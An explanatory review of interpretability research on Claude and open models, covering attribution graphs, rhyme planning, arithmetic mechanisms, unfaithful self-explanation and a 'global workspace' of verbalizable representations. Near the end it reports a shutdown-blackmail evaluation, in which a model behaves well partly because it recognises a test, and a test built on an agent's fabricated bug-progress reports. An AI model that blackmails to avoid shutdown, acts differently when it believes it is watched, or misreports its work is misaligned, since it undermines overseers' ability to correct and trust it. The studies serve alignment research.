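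The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also fix the attention weights and scaling factors at their values from the original model's run. The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because the error terms make up any shortfall, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

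### From active features to a graph

With the attention weights and scaling factors fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. An earlier feature contributes its strength times a weight, which covers every route through the residual stream and the attention heads that avoids other features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 2.5 and receives the following:

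| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| say a capital | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| error terms | | | 0.4 |

The total is 4.0, so the feature is active. Without Texas the total would be 2.0, and the feature would be off.

In an attribution graph, arrows represent contributions and connect the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. No arrows lead into an error term, so the graph can't show where that term's contribution came from.

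Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To decide which to keep, the software ignores their signs and converts the arrows into each node to shares that add up to 1. In the example, Texas supplies half of the input to "say Austin" and Dallas a tenth. If Dallas also supplies 80% of the input to Texas, its total influence on "say Austin" is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. For the whole graph, with the shares in a matrix A, the influence along paths of every length is

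B = A + A² + A³ + …

The software keeps the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by only 20%. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which Lindsey and colleagues test by changing features' contributions in that model. They chose the features' labels and groups before measuring the effects. Some agreement between the graph and the test results is still guaranteed, because the method holds activations fixed in the layers where it makes the change. They therefore give most weight to changes in the text the model produces.

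### A rhyme word before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, the choice of "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

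When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they steered the model from "rabbit" and "habit" towards "green", the last word changed only if they did so at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced the wording before the rhyme, helping to produce "like" in the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons.

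This couplet might be a special case because carrots suggest rabbits. To test this, the researchers activated the "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, activating "green" led the model to write "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

This shows that the model can write towards a word researchers choose for it, but doesn't show how often the model chooses such a word itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right feature, or the model may not have planned a word.

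### Two steps from Dallas to Austin

The Texas step in "the capital of the state containing Dallas" was less surprising, because earlier studies had found signs of two-step reasoning in language models. If Claude does take two steps, researchers should be able to disturb one step without disturbing the other.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but not the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something other than a capital.

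Replacing Texas with places other than California also worked, but places that were not US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the rest of the computation. Because the model also has a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin, the experiments don't show that it needs the Texas step to get this answer right.

### Concepts shared between languages

Researchers disagreed about whether language models work in English internally or have concepts that belong to no single language. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small". They found that it combined three parts: the operation (finding an opposite), the word to apply it to, and the language of the answer.

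They changed each part separately:

- Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- Replacing features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, made it give the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- Replacing the features that detect the prompt's language changed the language of the answer, but not its meaning.

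The first change worked only at about four times the features' normal strength or more. It is therefore stronger evidence that the features can perform this function in all three languages than that they perform it alone. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

A broader test used paragraphs on many subjects and their translations. For each pair of languages, the researchers measured what share of the features active in either version were active in both. Relative to unrelated paragraphs, the overlap between translations was much greater in the middle layers than near the input or output. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese.

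The shared features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to English words, while producing a word in another language relies more on extra features for that language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the concepts are multilingual but that English is the default for output.

### A refusal that a familiar name switches off

Initial training rewards plausible guesses, so a model might be expected to answer every question unless something stops it. Claude 3.5 Haiku does guess when it continues plain text. It completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although it had learned of no athlete by that name. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could not find a record of him.

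In a chat, the graph showed that the model declines to answer by default rather than guessing, because features for the chat format activate "can't answer" features. When the model recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and it can say "basketball". Activating the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise, made it name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them on the question about Jordan sometimes made it use words that suggest uncertainty.

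This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. Claude declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study.

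The account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the successful interventions required strengths far above the features' normal levels. The Karpathy example explains one invented answer, and others may have different causes.

Will Douglas Heaven reported in MIT Technology Review in 2026 that Anthropic had found a related split in Claude, where one part represents that bananas are yellow and another represents that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. This is a journalist's summary, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments with names.

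### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they describe this selection as biased. The four findings are therefore good evidence that these mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not that the mechanisms are typical of how the model works.

The most serious gap is attention. Because the method copies the attention weights, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues tested a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph showed that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not how an attention head found the right earlier word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature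 marking the text after "(B)", but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Even in the multilingual example, the step from "opposite" to "large" runs partly through attention that the graph can't show.

Error terms can also hide the computation. When a user asked in scrambled spelling for password-stealing software, Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

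Inactive features cause another difficulty, because a graph normally includes only active ones. The researchers had to compare Michael Jordan's graph with Batkin's to discover that recognising Jordan suppresses the "can't answer" features. Some features are also narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

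Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, object that readable substitutes for a model introduce researchers' own abstractions, which readers can mistake for the model's. The hand-made groups are open to this objection. The interventions partly answer it, because swapping the "Texas" group for the "California" group would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento" if the "Texas" group had nothing to do with Texas. But many slightly different groups might pass the same test.

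The imitation may also reach its outputs by different steps from the original. Ameisen and colleagues used the graph to estimate how much one feature influences another, then compared this with how much the second feature changed when they removed the first from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the corrected imitation and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

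The cross-layer design causes some of these differences. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with separate transcoders for each layer contained a path through seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer and did not show that Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. The number of steps in a graph is therefore a poor guide to the number in the model. For the Dallas prompt, though, this bias seems more likely to remove a real step such as Texas than to add a false one.

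### A circuit that researchers already knew

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on a task where its results can be compared with an earlier explanation. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that, depending on the starting year, raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

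Goodfire trained its own cross-layer transcoder, which had 589,824 features and a token accuracy of 59%. Goodfire selected influential features from the graph for the 1711 prompt, then varied the starting year and measured how much each feature directly raised or lowered the score of every possible answer.

As expected, some features promoted larger numbers, but the results were messier than in the earlier study. One of the most influential features promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

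Goodfire also found a feature that favoured even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, but the evidence is limited to examples and the feature's direct contributions to the scores. The feature could instead have two separate uses.

Using a single prompt may explain some of the mess, particularly the feature that works only for 11. Goodfire acknowledges that averaging over many prompts might reveal a cleaner circuit. The replication supports the method as a way to find relevant features quickly, but gives less reason to trust that a graph from one prompt describes how a model does the whole task. Researchers from Goodfire, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups produced further replications and extensions in a joint project on Neuronpedia,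 but Anthropic took part, so that project is not a fully independent check.

### Planning in open models

The rhyme finding has had the most follow-up, with mixed results. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step. Gemma therefore improvised the rhyme, as Anthropic's researchers had expected Claude to do.

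*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning than being able to decode a future word. A representation of the word must cause the model to write it later, and must also shape the words before it to fit. For example, a model might represent "Austin" while processing "The capital of Texas". That would count as planning only if the representation also helped produce the next word, "is", which the model could predict without that representation.

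The simplest test was "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The test covered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. "Accountant" features were active before the models wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many mistakes. Multiplying random features did not help.

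The plan for "accountant" seems to work through separate features that choose the article, because the interventions became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen blocked the effects that pass through other features. This is evidence against the objection that the "accountant" direction merely resembles the direction for "an" and no planning is involved. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation is less plausible for sentences such as "there is 1", where the researchers found similar planning. Ameisen works at Anthropic and was first author on *Circuit Tracing*, so this study is not fully independent either.

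The results were weaker for longer plans. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines of couplets, and the larger models rhymed more than half the time. These larger models often identified the rhyme in advance, but even they seldom shaped the line to lead up to a particular word. A model can therefore rhyme well without the kind of planning Claude did with "rabbit".

Two other studies seem to disagree about how common planning is. *What's the Plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open-weight models, and steering could change the rhyme a model produced. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and worked better in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched activations, they found that only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information.

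The two results are compatible, because researchers can change the rhyme by steering with a signal the model doesn't normally use. The other models Ma and Rui tested kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line. They could use "grab it" when they reached the rhyme, without choosing "rabbit" in advance.

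## Addition studied with four methods

To study how language models add, researchers have fitted a shape to activations, classified single neurons, drawn an attribution graph and asked the model how it adds. Some have concluded that models use trigonometry, and others that models have no single algorithm.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J (an open model with six billion parameters) 80.5%, and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. The models' tokenizers encode each number in this range as one token rather than as separate digits.

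In GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer, activations rose and fell in waves as the number increased, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also changed roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns in a formula for the activation of a number a:

h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The researchers fitted the matrix C to the activations. A point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix, and this helix has four circles that share one line. On the period-10 circle, 36 is in the same place as 6 and 96. On the period-100 circle, it is 36% of the way around. The researchers included the period of 100 partly because people count in tens.

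To test the formula, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number's token, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The table gives the rise at the layer where it was largest.

| What replaced the activation | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The real activation for the original number | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
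| The real activation, reduced to its nine main directions | 6.13 |
| A polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, but it failed when the researchers fitted it to the numbers in shuffled order. Removing the helix's directions hurt performance about as much as removing the whole activation. This is better evidence than researchers have for the weekday circles, which they showed only to be sufficient. On three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the nine main directions worked better than the helix, so GPT-J stores something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

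Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding their angles on these circles, as the small network trained on modular addition does. For 36 + 59, the period-10 circle has 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These add up to one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the period-100 circle, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95.

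In GPT-J, attention heads copy both helices to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into scores. But the researchers could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices, so it remains a hypothesis that they do it by turning. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, and that model may use other methods as well.

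Representing numbers on circles tolerates imprecision better than representing them on a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for numbers with an R² of 0.997. Adding two numbers' positions on that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

### Neurons with narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but looked at single neurons. One neuron in Llama 3 8B fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two identical operands.

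No single rule of this kind gives the answer, but a few together can. Suppose four neurons respond to 226 − 68:

| Rule added | Numbers that fit all rules so far |
|---|---|
| between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| even | 16 numbers |
| remainder 3 after division by 5 | 158, 168, 178 |
| between 140 and 165 | 158 |

In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough for the model to do arithmetic almost as well as usual. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. The researchers defined the types by inspecting neurons and counted a match when more than 60% of the prompts overlapped, so another team might get a different percentage.

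They then removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. In a second test, they removed neurons for all the rules that applied to each problem. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. The researchers could therefore use the rules to predict which neurons a problem depended on.

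Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". It is more general than a memorised table of sums, but they see no single procedure that coordinates the rules.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 95

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 shows two paths that work side by side:

| Rough path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|
| add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
| add something near 36 to something near 60 | add something ending in 6 to something ending in 9 |
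| the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

The numbers ending in 5 closest to 92 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 gets the most support because it is three away. The rough path can be wrong by several units without changing the answer. The rough path also doesn't need a carry, because it works with the full numbers and its estimate already includes the ten from 6 + 9.

The middle row of the table is necessary for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up a contribution u from the first number and v from the second, and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The two totals can be regrouped:

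[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that detects particular combinations, such as a 6 with a 9.

When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91. Both answers have the wrong last digit but are about the right size, which suggests that the paths are separate, although the researchers caution against concluding much from the exact digits.

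The model uses its feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 in many contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found it active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicted the year 1995, which matches counting volumes from 1959 (1959 + 36 = 1995). When they replaced this feature with the one for numbers that end in 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama models also reuse base-10 addition for cyclic concepts.

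### Asking the model

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to answer 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it got 95. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers computed the graph for the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, and nothing corresponding to carrying the 1.

A model's explanation of how it adds can differ from how it actually adds, because training rewards adding and explaining separately. After "36 + 59 =", any computation that makes "95" more likely lowers the loss. After a question about how to add, the loss falls when the model predicts what people write, and people usually describe the method they learned at school. The model can predict this text without checking it against the features that produced its own answer.

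This case is weaker evidence against self-reports than it may seem. Part of the explanation was accurate, since the model does treat 6 + 9 as a memorised fact. The question was also ambiguous. People who ask "how did you get that?" often want a method they can check, so Claude could have given the school method even if it had some access to its own computation. The graph can also miss features, so the lack of a carry in it doesn't prove that the model didn't use one. Nor is the reply evidence of deliberate deception, which would require the model to have access to its real method and conceal it.

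A better test would be to change how a model computes an answer and check whether its explanation changes to match. One question about one sum is also weak evidence about whether models can report other internal states.

### Rules that read a helix

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into a camp that finds algorithms and a camp that finds heuristics. But a neuron can apply a narrow rule precisely because it reads a helix. Suppose a neuron takes a weighted sum of the coordinates on one circle and fires when the result is above 0.95. If n is the sum of the two numbers, suitable weights give the following:

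| Circle | What the neuron computes | Sums from 0 to 99 that make it fire |
|---|---|---|
| period 10 | cos(2π(n − 5)/10) | those ending in 5 |
| period 100 | cos(2π(n − 92)/100) | 87 to 97 |

Only 95 activates both neurons. Studying them one at a time would reveal a last-digit rule and a range rule, while studying the residual stream would reveal circles. The two paths in Haiku's graph split the calculation in a similar way.

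Evidence from GPT-J directly supports this reading. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the inputs of the 1% of neurons that mattered most for addition, and found mainly the helix's periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced those inputs with the fitted waves, the neurons retained about 75% of their performance. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a similar division in earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, where MLPs approximate the size of the answer with slow waves and attention layers use fast waves for remainders.

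The helix does not explain every rule, though. Haiku has features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and Anthropic's researchers could not describe these as waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark also note that some of the Llama 3 neurons in the other study have patterns unlike any they identified in GPT-J. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that rule-like neurons belong to separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. Its evidence is a small exploratory analysis, which found, for example, that the units circuit has a neuron for even results.

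Models may also differ in how they add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that waves in number representations are universal, but that only some combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer produce circles on which a linear classifier can separate numbers by remainder. When models learn addition from scratch and the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the representations vary with the optimizer.

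Researchers could test how much the rules depend on the helix by moving 36 to the position of 37 on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, while leaving the rest of its activation unchanged. If all the last-digit neurons read these circles, they should switch together and the answer should become 96. Any neurons that rely on another record of the number should continue to support 95.

### What the errors show

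Wrong answers also help distinguish between the accounts. A model that used the school method and sometimes failed to carry would give answers ten too low, but only when the units digits add up to ten or more. If a model found the last digit and the size separately, its answers could be ten too high or too low whether or not the sum required a carry.

GPT-J's wrong answers were ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that sums with a carry were not significantly more common among answers that were ten too low. They traced the errors to the final step, where the model's scores peak at every tenth number and tend to be higher for smaller numbers.

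Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 8B fails on some problems because too few rules cover them. They compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. The incorrect answers had more neurons with applicable rules on average, the opposite of what we would expect if too few rules caused the errors, but those neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

Harder sums produce a different kind of error. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, which it does one digit at a time from the left. To write each digit, it needs the total of that column and the carry from the columns to its right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. The columns to the right of the hundreds contribute

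14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit is 6. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this quantity with some noise before rounding. A true value of 0.98 could then be estimated as 1.02, making the digit one too high, whereas the same error at 0.5 would not change the digit. The errors they observed were concentrated near whole numbers, as this predicts. An exact carrying procedure would not be especially prone to error at 0.98.

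Qwen3-4B therefore seems to combine an exact local result with a rough estimate, much as Haiku does. Missed carries explain many of Qwen3-4B's errors but do not explain GPT-J's. The difference may arise because GPT-J produces the whole answer as one token.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the rules depend on how a problem is written. In three Llama 3 models, they found a compact set of rule neurons common to bare sums such as "36 + 59 =", word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

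Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit. The overlap between formats supports the claim that the circuit is shared, but the repairs are weaker evidence about what caused the failures. The researchers copied activations from the layers where the answer can already be decoded, so the repairs may have worked just by inserting the right answer. The original mistake could have occurred earlier, for example when the model picked the numbers out of the word problem.

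## Internal states a model can report

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it had added 36 and 59, but a model may still be able to report other things about its internal activity. To check such a report, researchers need to know the right answer, and the easiest way is to create the internal state themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, does this with a method called concept injection, in which a researcher adds a concept's direction to a model's activations and asks the model whether it notices anything.

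Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried a variant on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and they wrote the start of its answer, which claimed that it had detected one. Without an injection, the model was most likely to name "elephant" as the thought. When they added a direction for "lightning" throughout the user's message, it named "lightning". It named the injected concept in more than half of the trials.

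The injection made the model say "lightning" only when it had to name the thought. But the researchers had supplied the claim of detection, and the model named a thought, "elephant," even when nothing had been injected. The experiment therefore tests whether the model can identify an injected concept, not whether it can detect that an injection has occurred.

### The Jacobian lens

The "lightning" direction came from a new tool, the Jacobian lens. For every layer and every token in the vocabulary, the lens gives the direction that, on average over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token immediately or later in the text.

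To build the lens, the researchers consider a very small change to one number in the residual stream at layer k and position t. They compute how much this changes each number in the final layer's stream, at the same position and at every later position t′. The ratios between these changes form a matrix called the Jacobian. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

Jₖ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(k, t)

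To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last step. If U holds the output vectors of all tokens and "norm" is the model's rescaling, the scores are

U · norm(Jₖh)

Averaging matters because a concept can affect the output differently in different prompts. In a question about legs, for example, strengthening "spider" makes the model more likely to say "8". Over many prompts such effects mostly cancel, leaving the tendency to say "spider".

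The older logit lens leaves out Jₖ and applies the last step directly to the middle layer, which works only if the middle and final layers store a concept along the same direction. Suppose the stream has two numbers, a middle layer stores "spider" along (1, 0), the output vector for "spider" is (0, 1), and the later layers, on average, turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). For the activation (3, 0), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The Jacobian lens converts the activation to (0, 3), which gives a score of 3 (leaving out the rescaling). The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers of Claude, but the Jacobian lens gives readable words at earlier layers.

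The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so enough of these vectors could be combined to produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of only a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such sum. These components never account for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

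The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they show the token the model is about to write. In between, they often include words for things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, the model is given code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, and the readout includes "ERROR".

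### Five properties of a workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space has five properties that researchers associate with conscious access in people.

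At the most basic level, people can report what they are conscious of. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before Claude gave it as the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's strengths along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors, leaving everything else unchanged, and Claude answered "Rugby".

They tested whether any representation of a concept would have worked just as well. For each concept, they computed a vector from the model's activations when someone asked about it, then split the vector into two parts: its J-space component, which typically held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. They later did the same with questions that require an unstated intermediate step, where the J-space component held 10% to 15%.

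| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Two-step answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors from the Jacobian lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The two-step questions test silent reasoning. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the readout although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer matching the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readouts in Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

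People can also decide to keep something in mind, and the researchers tested whether Claude could do the same. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", "orange" reached the top of the readout. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". Without an instruction, the target words almost never appeared. The fruit example is weak evidence of control, because mentioning a concept could bring it into the readout almost as strongly as telling Claude to think about it. The arithmetic example is better evidence, because the prompt contains neither "nine" nor "seven".

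In a test with 40 concepts, researchers told the model not to think about a particular concept, but the concept still reached the top five words of the readout in nearly every trial. "Damn" appeared in 82% of these trials, and never when the researchers told the model to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret "damn" as the model registering its failure, but they acknowledge that the instruction alone might produce the word.

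A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model answered three questions with China's capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer 76 times, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 times. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The failures were concentrated among concepts that had been weak in the readout before the swap, so the model may represent those concepts in some other way.

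The last property is that routine processing should not need the workspace. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while it read the question that followed. Claude then called the passage French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks.

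The character count that Claude uses to break lines gave a similar result. When the model continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines correctly even though no numbers appeared in the J-space readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65 but had no effect on line breaks. The swap adds little to the evidence from the correct line breaks, because the J-space held no numbers to exchange while the model was continuing the text.

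It is hard to say in advance which tasks count as routine. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define automatic processing in a language model as processing that doesn't need the J-space. The fifth property would then be true of any model by definition, so the claim is informative only for tasks that people would agree beforehand are routine, as they probably would for continuing a text in the same language.

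### What breaks without the J-space

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid blocking it from saying its answer.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Scores on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and trivia fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model could still classify a text's sentiment, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could read the intermediate results from its own text.

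This division fits the idea of a workspace for flexible reasoning, but not perfectly. Trivia questions need little reasoning, and Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space. The tasks that survived also offer a few possible answers or contain the answer in the prompt, whereas the others require the model to produce its own words. Removing directions that promote words might harm those other tasks for that reason alone. But this would not easily explain the failures on two-step questions, where the answer is the next word, because the researchers left the directions for the most likely next words in place.

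More selective removals had more specific effects. In a test that tempts Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout early in the prompt. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71% of runs it wrote that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the vectors for these and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs and wrote that the situation was a test in only 3%. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, but it still refused in most runs.

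If the J-space consists of things the model might say, then training the model to say something in one situation should affect how it acts when it doesn't say it. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks with questions such as what the most honest course would be, and trained it to answer with ethical reflections. They then tested it without these questions, on progress reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score. On a second test of deception, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement.

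### Comments from the theory's authors

Anthropic invited comments from outside researchers, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had worked out with Jean-Pierre Changeux how neurons could implement a global workspace. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it gives their hypothesis a mechanistic version that researchers can test. They find it most interesting that the workspace emerged in training, although nobody had designed it. The tests they proposed are more informative than their approval, because they had discussed drafts with Anthropic's team and have a stake in their own theory.

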